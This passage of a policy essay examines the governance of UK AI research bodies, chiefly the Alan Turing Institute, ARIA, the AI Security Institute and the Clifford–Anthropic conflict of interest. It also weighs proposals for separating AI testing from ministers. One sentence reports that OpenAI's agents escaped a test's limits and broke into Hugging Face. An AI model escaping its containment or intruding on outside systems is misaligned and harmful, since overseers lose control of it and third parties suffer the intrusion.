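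The new chief executive, George Williamson, used to run the government unit that builds gadgets for the intelligence agencies. He told the Guardian in October 2026 that "national resilience" would be the main focus (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). The work would range from protecting critical systems to detecting disinformation from hostile states, and might include small, nationally owned AI models for start-ups. Williamson argued that Britain should not depend only on systems that others could restrict or switch off, and cited the American government's temporary block in June on foreign access to Anthropic's best models. His argument supports public research that no AI company controls, but a government adviser could have made the same argument.

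The Alan Turing Institute was also looking for a new chair in July 2026. The successful candidate would need security clearance, which the government can refuse. The requirement is reasonable for someone who will deal with intelligence agencies, but it gives officials an informal veto over the head of a board that ministers don't appoint.

*Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (Jones, 2026) reports that a midterm review found the institute was making "positive progress" on value for money by the end of November. By then Kyle had got the mission, the new leadership and the relationships with defence, which were nearly everything in the letter.

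Even so, separate legal status made some difference. At the AI Security Institute, Kyle announced a new name and new limits on the same day. The Turing Institute, a charity, took about fifteen months to move from the letter to the new focus, which gave journalists, staff, peers and a regulator time to examine the change. It also kept some of its older work. In July 2026 it was advertising jobs in its environment directorate as well as in defence, and it listed climate among its subjects. Health, which Innes and Gurr had promised to continue, was missing from that list, though this doesn't prove that the research has stopped.

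### What ARIA's act protects

ARIA still depends on a minister's grant, but its statute gives it more independence. The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) makes it a corporation that is not a servant of the Crown and does not hold Crown property. The act lets ARIA do research itself or pay others to do it, and give particular weight to projects that could bring large benefits but will probably fail.

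The secretary of state appoints the chair and the other non-executive members of ARIA's board, except the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who has a seat automatically. Non-executives must be in the majority. As Business Secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng also appointed the first chief executive, Ilan Gur, when Matt Clifford, a technology investor, became chair, according to SaxBam's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*. After that, the chair appoints the chief executive and the other executives, and the minister can refuse consent only on grounds of national security. The same limit applies to removing an executive.

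The chair has much less security than the chief executive. A minister can dismiss the chair, like any other non-executive member, for long absence, for unfitness, or on "such other grounds as the Secretary of State considers appropriate". A court might strike down an absurd reason, but this is close to dismissal at will. A minister who cannot dismiss the chief executive can therefore replace the chair with someone who would choose a different kind of chief executive when that post next falls vacant. A chief executive's term can last at most five years, and nobody can serve more than two terms.

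Ministers may give ARIA directions only when they consider it "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". Kyle cited national security to justify the demand on the Turing Institute, so this limit may be weaker than it looks. A minister who wanted ARIA to do more defence research could try to use the power, although a general preference for defence would be a poor reason to override a body that Parliament deliberately set apart from ministers. ARIA must obey a valid direction, whereas the Turing Institute's trustees could legally have ignored Kyle's letter.

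The agreement between ARIA and its sponsor department goes further than the act. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) states that "Decisions on the programme portfolio will be set by ARIA, not ministers". This covers whole programmes as well as single proposals, so it is broader than the Haldane principle. The agreement also states that ARIA will communicate its results "without political restriction or interference" and control when it does so. But it gives neither side any legal powers or duties, and it was due for review by January 2026.

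The agreement also reduced the Treasury's control over ARIA's spending. ARIA needed Treasury approval for only one business case covering its whole first multi-year settlement, and risky research would not count as the "novel" or "contentious" spending that needs special approval. Most public research bodies have less freedom. The UK government's *Independent Review of the UK's Research, Development and Innovation Organisational Landscape* (2023), led by the biologist Paul Nurse, found that government rules, especially the Treasury's, wasted researchers' time, and that pay restrictions severely constrained public bodies. ARIA is only partly free of these constraints, because the minister must still consent to its staff's pay.

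Unless Parliament changes the law, no minister may dissolve ARIA until February 2032, ten years after its act passed. From then on, a minister can dissolve it by regulations, but must first consult ARIA and get the approval of both Houses. The ten-year protection suits research that may take that long to show results, but it does not guarantee funding. Under the act, the secretary of state "may" make grants, with conditions, so a minister could keep ARIA in existence but give it no money.

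| Power | Alan Turing Institute | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | The board appoints trustees and the chief executive | The minister appoints and can dismiss the chair, who appoints the chief executive |
| Remit | The trustees decide, within the charity's purposes | ARIA decides, unless a minister invokes national security |
| Money | Mainly public grants, with some private income | A minister's grant, with conditions |
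| Staff and contracts | Its own | Its own, but the minister must approve pay |
| Publication | The institute decides | ARIA decides, under an agreement without legal force |
| Access to information | No right to demand it | No right to demand it, except through conditions on its own grants |
| Existence | No minister can abolish it, but it could hardly survive without public money | Safe from ministers until 2032 |

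### The chair who joined Anthropic

Clifford had also advised the Prime Minister on AI. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Clifford, still ARIA's chair, planned to take a job at Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers. The science minister described what followed in a letter to the Commons science committee (McDonald, 2026).

Officials first assessed whether Clifford could do both jobs and concluded that he could, with safeguards. The department's interim permanent secretary agreed to these in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use information from ARIA to help the company. His appointment by Anthropic became public on 2 September.

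Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), calls the new post "a global lobbying role" and says that keeping the ARIA chair would create "a clear conflict of interest", since much of ARIA's research involves AI. Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict could be too serious to manage by recusal (leaving the room for certain decisions). McDonald's reply covers the first two points but gives no example of a conflict too serious for recusal.

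Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, so that the new role would not become "a distraction" from ARIA's work, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Onwurah said that questions remained. McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor, on these conditions:

- Clifford would keep out of any decision that could affect the AI industry in ways that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
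- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic during the period.
- Clifford would not use the post to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile, and would report any public position of the company's that might conflict with the chair's duties.
- ARIA would report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

The terms seem stricter than those of August, at least as McDonald summarises them, although they applied to a chair who would leave in two months rather than one who planned to stay. They also restricted ARIA, which would have had to postpone a project with Anthropic because of its chair's other job, even if that project had been the best use of public money that autumn.

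Recusal works well when a conflict is occasional, such as when a trustee leaves a meeting about whether the charity should rent a building the trustee owns. It works much less well for a chair whose employer has an interest in nearly every part of a field. A programme on new kinds of computer chip might help Anthropic or its competitors, and the chair would have to judge which before deciding whether to leave the meeting. The chair also appoints ARIA's executives, who would make the decisions in the chair's absence.

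None of this means Clifford did anything wrong. The department knew about the job a month before the public did, McDonald reports no breach of the safeguards, and the resignation came within days of the first public objection. A research agency also benefits from a chair who knows the industry. But ARIA's act, which limits ministers with some care, does little to limit the influence of companies. When the bill was in the House of Lords, peers proposed changing how ministers choose the board. One amendment in UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* would have required a proposed chair to appear before a Commons committee first. An amendment in another list would have barred anyone who had been a minister or civil servant in the previous five years from becoming a non-executive. The act includes neither proposal, and neither would have stopped a sitting chair from accepting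 a job at an AI company.

### The sponsor department as a safeguard

The department was the body best placed to protect ARIA's independence from Anthropic, though it might also threaten that independence itself. Under the act, only the secretary of state can dismiss a chair. The rest of the board could have objected, and the committee could ask questions and publish the answers, but neither could have removed Clifford. The secretary of state can also make regulations on how ARIA handles conflicts of interest. Under the 2023 agreement, a senior official in the department assesses the chair every year after consulting the other non-executives. The agreement also makes the chair responsible for ensuring that ARIA has a "robust conflict of interest policy".

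ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist cannot use the act to make ARIA disclose how often its chair missed a discussion. The department is not exempt and may release what it holds about ARIA. The public could therefore, at least in principle, find out about the safeguards through the fortnightly reports, which it could not have done if ARIA had kept the matter to itself.

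Officials found the conflict early and wrote rules for it, but the arrangement they accepted lasted only four days after it became public. They may have been right that the conflict was manageable, and the critics may have been too severe. Alternatively, the department may have been distracted, because the Prime Minister had announced the break-up of DSIT, ARIA's previous sponsor, only nine days before officials heard about the job. McDonald has since asked officials to look at strengthening the new department's procedures for conflicts of interest.

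A sponsoring department can't fully protect a body from companies' influence, because the government wants their investment and buys their products. The committee had less at stake, and the letter from its chair, Onwurah, seems to have had more effect in two days than the department's safeguards had in a month, although Clifford may have been reconsidering anyway. But if Parliament had made ARIA completely separate from ministers without giving anyone else the power to remove a chair with a conflict of interest, no one could have removed Clifford for ignoring the letter.

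The Turing Institute is exposed to companies in a different way. Its trustees can reduce their dependence on ministers by raising private money, but in August 2025 they were already promising to respect the interests of private funders. Some companies also welcomed the institute's turn to defence. Louis Mosley, head of the British arm of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, told the BBC that it was a good idea. Palantir's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but companies as well as ministers have preferences about what a national AI institute studies.

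### Hosts in Japan, South Korea and Singapore

In 2024, three Asian governments placed their AI safety institutes inside organisations that already had legal personality. This gave the institutes an experienced employer for their staff without making them separate legal bodies.

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute that February within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry. The agency signs contracts in its own name, but the minister appoints its head and sets its medium-term goals. South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded body with a long record in telecommunications. The host institute belongs to a system that the science ministry oversees. In May, Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute,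 two years after government agencies had put S$50 million into the centre.

In each case, the government could break up a ministry, as it did with DSIT, without moving the researchers' contracts. The hosts are still public or publicly funded, so the pressure that worked on the Turing Institute could work on them too. The university probably offers the most protection, since academics expect to publish and have other research to go back to. The researchers' independence would be tested if one of the three bodies published a finding that embarrassed its government, such as one about a model the government was promoting. Singapore's researchers could then lose the grant but still have an employer, at least until their contracts ran out.

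## Arguments for and against moving AI research away from ministers

People who want to move AI testing away from ministers mostly argue that outsiders won't trust it otherwise. Their opponents say that elected ministers have to answer for the risks of AI, and that testers outside government would know less and have less influence. In Britain, a think tank, a campaign group and a committee of MPs have all made proposals that would affect the AI Security Institute. The proposals from the campaign group and the MPs would do more to increase the state's power over AI companies than to reduce ministers' power over the institute.

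### Whether outsiders believe the findings

Supporters of separation argue that test results are useful only if people outside government believe them, and that people believe a body's good results only if they think it could also have published bad ones. They conclude that people won't believe good results from an institute that a minister can overrule, even if the minister never interferes.

Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. An independent institute detects 90% of dangerous models, never raises a false alarm and publishes all its findings. If it reports that the model seems safe, the chance of danger falls to about 4%. But if a minister has half of the institute's alarming results changed to reassuring ones, the chance of danger after a reassuring report is about 19%, so the report is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

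Warnings from an institute under ministerial control are as believable as those from an independent one, and perhaps more so, because the minister would have preferred not to publish them. Ministerial control mainly makes the institute's reassurances less believable, which is a serious problem for a government that wants people to use AI. Blair McDougall, a minister who works on industrial strategy, told MPs that companies' use of AI was often shallow, partly because people did not know how far to trust it (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

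One reply is that outsiders can check many of the results. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and a developer can confirm each one by repeating the attack, whoever employs the tester. Several other national institutes also use its testing software. But this reply is weaker when the institute reports finding no faults. Even a hundred failed attacks don't prove that a model has none, so readers have to trust that the testers looked hard and reported everything.

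### A government that wants AI to grow

Another argument for separation is that ministers want the AI industry to grow, bad test results could slow that growth, and people tend to play down evidence against their own plans. The first premise is easy to support. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 that he had negotiated for 100,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to come to Britain, and that AI Growth Zones had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the government had concentrated on the benefits for growth, though it had also taken important steps against some risks, especially to national security.

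The second premise is true of some findings but not others. A fault in one company's model is very unlikely to stop anyone from building a data centre in Wales, but a finding that nobody knows how to make the next generation of models safe might do so.

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that a government also has a strong interest in avoiding a disaster, because voters would blame it for one. They can point to the 2026 Budget, which put another £500 million into a package that covers testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. But this interest doesn't fully offset the interest in attracting investment. A minister can announce an investment this year, while a disaster may happen under a successor or never, and nobody gets much credit for preventing one.

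Separation from ministers might also replace one conflict of interest with another. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues that there is a strong case for exploring whether industry should contribute to the cost of safety testing. A body that depended on developers' fees would have a reason to avoid upsetting them.

A simpler remedy is to give the institute to a minister with no responsibility for growth, such as the home secretary. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest and keep the institute's access to secrets. However, the home secretary also sits in a cabinet that wants investment, and would probably push the institute further towards work on crime and terrorism.

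### Outlasting a minister

Good testing depends on comparing models over several years, and on experienced people staying to do it. Ministers seldom stay long, and new ones like to change things, so a body that a minister can rearrange at will is likely to lose time and staff. The AI Security Institute served three prime ministers in its first three years. It pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so its researchers must have other reasons for staying, and some presumably care whether their project will exist next year.

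The institute has come through two changes of prime minister, one of them a change of party, and has plenty of money, which is the obvious argument against moving it away from ministers. Burnham, who is Labour, gave the Conservative Rishi Sunak credit for setting it up, according to the transcript that Byrne published. So political agreement has protected the institute for three years without an act of Parliament. But the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also had political support at first, and lost it within about three years.

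Permanence also has a drawback, because a law that fixed the testing priorities of 2024 would already look out of date. Parliament can avoid this problem by fixing only a body's existence and general purpose in law and leaving the programme to its directors, as it did with ARIA.

### Who answers for decisions about risk

The main democratic argument for keeping testers close to ministers is that people whom voters can remove should decide how much danger to accept in return for better medicines or faster growth, because experiments cannot settle that question. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that decisions about acceptable risks must ultimately rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. Burnham likewise said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to the Prime Minister's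 Office.

These premises are right, but they support ministers' control over decisions, not over measurements. A minister can answer for allowing a model into hospitals without having edited the report on it. Editing the report makes the minister less accountable, because MPs can judge the decision fairly only if they know what the testers found, and a minister who controls the report can remove findings that count against the decision.

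Ministers have a stronger claim over the institute's priorities, as they do in publicly funded research generally. That justifies letting them add questions and fund the work to answer them, but not remove a question because they fear the answer.

### Secrets, speed and influence

Opponents of separation also argue that testers need classified information, that ministers sometimes need advice within hours, and that advice is useless if nobody powerful reads it. A unit inside government can more easily get classified information, advise ministers quickly and have its advice read by people with power. On Saturday 28 November 2026, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. The institute's warning letter followed on Sunday. On Monday the Prime Minister's Office announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before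 the G20 meeting in Miami, and that other countries could draw on its expertise.

Legislation can give a separate body access to government information, and its employees can hold security clearances. But secret services share information most readily with people they know, and secrecy laws override even the Office for Budget Responsibility's right of access. The need for secret information is therefore a good argument for keeping the research under ministers, at least for tests that involve weapons. Speed is a weak argument, since a separate body can also act at short notice, including at weekends.

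Influence is the hardest of these advantages to replace, because Parliament can make ministers reply to a report but can't make them take it seriously. However, closeness to ministers also creates a conflict of interest here. Once the institute has helped to write international standards, it will have to test whether models that meet them are safe. If they aren't, the institute will be reporting on its own mistake as well as the Prime Minister's.

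### Companies' cooperation

The institute works best when it can test a model before release, but it has no legal right to do so. Companies cooperate partly because they want good relations with the government. This suggests that a body more independent of ministers would have less to offer companies and might lose access. It might then try to please the companies to regain access.

On 9 September 2026, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, which looks like a test of this argument. People in Britain feared that from then on only Washington would review the most advanced models.

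Cavanaugh and Camilleri also cite a later Politico report, published on 24 September, that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't connect the White House's request with Anthropic's refusal, which was in the news two weeks before Politico's story. The request may explain the refusal, if officials made it some time before Politico learned of it, or Anthropic may have had its own reasons. The White House had probably affected British access earlier in the year too. In July, Byrne told Narayan that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models "in recent weeks".

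The institute was part of the Cabinet Office when it lost access, so its loss of access is not evidence that distance from ministers drives companies away. If Anthropic acted alone, being close to the Prime Minister did not give the institute enough leverage. If the White House was responsible, closeness may have been more useful, because a British minister can raise the matter with Washington, while a charity would have little power to bargain. But American officials might object less to a university testing an American model than to a foreign government doing so. That is only a guess, because nobody has tried it with the most advanced models.

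The institute's access to models had been unreliable from the start, despite the enthusiasm of the ministers who founded it. Before the 2024 election, a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access, since refusing broke the agreement companies had made at the 2023 summit.

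The worry about dependence on companies is more convincing. Byrne told Burnham in November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may have protected real secrets, but an evaluator that works by invitation is badly placed to challenge them, because the company can choose another evaluator next time.

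A government body can also become too close to the companies it tests. Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report* lists stronger governance and transparency in both DSIT and the institute among a House of Lords committee's main recommendations. The aim was to prevent "regulatory capture", where an official body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. Dependence on companies is therefore a reason to give testers a legal right of access, wherever they work.

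Such a right would have limits. The firms that build most of the leading models are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might respond by delaying its models' release there. And if the American government forbade a company to share a model, a British act requiring it to do so would only put the company under conflicting laws.

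### Three proposals for the institute

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that the former prime minister founded, published its proposal in September 2024 after consulting people from industry, universities and civil society. At the time, newspapers were reporting that the government planned to turn the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, into an arm's-length body. The think tank supported the plan and wanted an act to make the testing institute an independent technical body with "operational freedom and limited political control". The body would develop ways of testing models, promote international standards and support outside assessors, but would have no regulatory powers.

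The argument for withholding regulatory powers is that companies talk more openly to a scientist than to an official who might fine them. The Tony Blair Institute expected such powers to destroy companies' trust. The premise is plausible, but trust did not keep companies supplying models to Britain in September 2026. The argument would also matter less if the law required companies to hand over their models, although their engineers could still choose how much to explain.

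The Tony Blair Institute cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning because the centre never got its promised independence and became less effective as a result. One suggested model is the National Data Guardian, who has statutory independence from the health department and issues guidance on the use of patients' data, while a separate regulator enforces the law. This is a good precedent for separating advice from enforcement. But writing guidance is cheap, whereas testing AI takes supercomputers and many specialists, so an AI testing body would depend far more on its funder. The other model, America's NIST, looks weaker than it did in 2024 because officials have since restricted what its AI centre can publish.

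ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* goes much further. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, wants to turn the institute into "an independent AI regulator" under its department. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence:

- A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or steps of arithmetic.
- A data centre or cloud provider would need one if its computers could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second.
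- A company that built applications on a licensed model would need one too, though approval would be automatic if it did not significantly increase the model's abilities.

An AI Security Board, advised by a new group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model. The regulator would also enforce bans on certain kinds of AI, including systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve other AIs.

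Licensing data centres would be a very large job. A data centre at the licensing limit would need 10²⁵ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to train one model at the training threshold. Many operators would therefore need a licence even though they could not train an advanced model in any useful time. The institute's researchers might spend much of their week processing applications.

Legal powers would reduce the institute's dependence on companies' goodwill, but not on ministers. ControlAI's proposal contains no rule on who would appoint the board, who would set the budget or whether the regulator could publish without permission. Ministers would also have more reason to interfere, because refusing one licence could cost the country a large investment. A body that has licensed a model has an incentive not to discover later that the model is dangerous.

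ControlAI has since drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI and create powers to monitor and control work that might lead to it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

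The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026. Seven of its eleven members belonged to the governing party. The committee called the institute's work invaluable but noted that the institute is not a regulator. It also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's rules and made recommendations on each. The gaps include no statutory powers over access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release.

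The committee's summary does not specify who would hold the new powers. A separate regulator would best fit the committee's reasoning, because the committee wants the government to decide which risks to accept and researchers to inform that decision. The institute could then test a model without having to defend an earlier decision to allow it. The regulator might ignore the institute's findings, but Parliament could at least question both bodies.

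The table compares the proposals of the Tony Blair Institute and ControlAI with the committee's summary, which deals mainly with powers over companies.

| Power | Independent technical body | Institute as regulator | Committee's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Less political control, but no rule on appointments | A new board, but no rule on who appoints it | Not covered |
| Remit | An act would set broad technical tasks | An act would add licensing and enforcement | Not covered |
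| Money | More openness about spending, and perhaps contributions from industry | Not covered | Not covered |
| Staff and contracts | "Operational freedom", without detail | Not covered | Protect the institute's access to talent |
| Publication | A mandate to share findings, subject to trade secrets | Not covered | Not covered |
| Access to information | Reporting duties on large developers | Developers must submit risk plans to get a licence | Statutory powers over access to models |
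| Existence | An act would protect it | An act would protect it | Not covered |

Only the Tony Blair Institute aims to reduce ministers' control, and even its proposal is vague about appointments and budgets, through which ministers could most easily regain that control. Companies could also use the exception for trade secrets to block embarrassing findings, unless the act specified who decides what counts as a secret.

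### The government's position

Ministers once seemed ready to legislate. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* reports that Kyle had said Labour would put the voluntary codes for advanced AI "on a statutory footing" and make developers release their safety data. The article uses this to argue for a statutory institute with regulatory powers, though Kyle's quoted words are about the codes. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Clark (2025) was still telling MPs on 8 July 2025 that the government would introduce AI legislation. Ten days later, Clark did not mention a bill when another MP asked about statutory powers for the institute.

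Since then the official position has been that existing regulators should control most AI "at the point of use". For example, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, and the financial regulator with AI in banks. Baroness Lloyd gave this answer in October 2025 when asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Narayan (April 2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform the government's decisions.

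Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, replies that regulating AI industry by industry can be less efficient. One regulator could require a developer once to make its model resist attempts to get round its safeguards, instead of leaving several regulators to deal with the problem in different industries. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, which leaves gaps where people who suffer harm may get no redress.

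Pressure on the government grew in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In September, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Soon afterwards, at Labour's conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

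Narayan's reason was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train an advanced language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". Training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to lawsuits but is unlikely to be a crime. Even if Narayan were right about the law, the law would do nothing about the American and Chinese models that people in Britain already use.

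In November, Burnham proposed letting independent experts check how developers manage risks, and suggested that some might work inside the companies. He asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help with "independent evaluation". In both cases he meant independence from AI companies.

Clark and Lloyd explained in their answers why ministers don't want the institute to regulate companies. They gave no reason for ministers to control what it studies or reports, because nobody had asked about that. The government could accept their answers and still adopt the Tony Blair Institute's proposal. Its own policy provides an argument for doing so. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that the institute's findings would inform the existing regulators. A regulator that has to act against a popular product based on those findings will want to know that no minister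 has altered them.

### Separating findings from policy

An evaluation involves choosing a danger to study, running the test, describing the result, comparing it with a limit and deciding what to do. Testers can run the test and describe the result independently without taking over the final decision, but responsibility for choosing the danger and comparing the result with a limit is harder to divide.

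Testers need control over how their results are described, because a right to publish the data is not enough if a minister can choose the words that go with it. Suppose that 12 of 60 novices complete a laboratory task without an AI model, and 21 of another 60 complete it with a model's help. The success rate rises from 20% to 35%, but with groups this small, the true increase could plausibly be anything from about zero to 31 percentage points. A nervous minister might want the report to say that the test found no clear effect, while an alarmed researcher might write that the model could more than double a novice's chances. The numbers are consistent with both descriptions, so the testers should also publish the uncertainty to let others challenge the one they choose.

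Ministers should set the limit on how much a model may raise novices' success, and defend it in Parliament, because no experiment can show which limit is right. This model would fail on the best estimate if the government had ruled out any model that raised novices' success by more than 10 percentage points, but would pass if it had ruled out only models that doubled their success. Ministers need to choose the limit before the test, because if they wait for the result, they can pick one that the model meets.

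Ministers and researchers need to share the choice of what the institute studies. Ministers can reasonably ask for tests on fraud or terrorism, but researchers may notice a danger that no minister has heard of. Legislation could reserve part of the institute's budget for questions its directors choose and let ministers direct the rest. A minister could still cut the whole budget, but the reserved share would make it harder to quietly drop a single awkward subject.

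If a bad published result automatically stopped a model's release, the testers would in effect be making the decision, and companies and ministers would put pressure on them. The testers would be under less pressure if ministers could ignore the result without comment, but they might achieve little. A reasonable compromise is to make ministers reply in public by a deadline, as they once promised to do for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Ministers could still allow the release, but they would have to give their reasons.

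The government could move the evaluators to a separate body with its own director and keep a small team in the Cabinet Office to advise the Prime Minister, explain findings and work on international agreements. Some knowledge would be lost between the two groups, and the advisers might become more influential than the evaluators. But the advisers could help to write a standard without also having to report that it had failed.

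The division of work between researchers and ministers depends on ministers deciding which harms and levels of risk from AI Britain will accept. They have not yet done so, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts this first on its list of gaps. Until they do, researchers who call a model dangerous will have to decide for themselves how much danger is too much.
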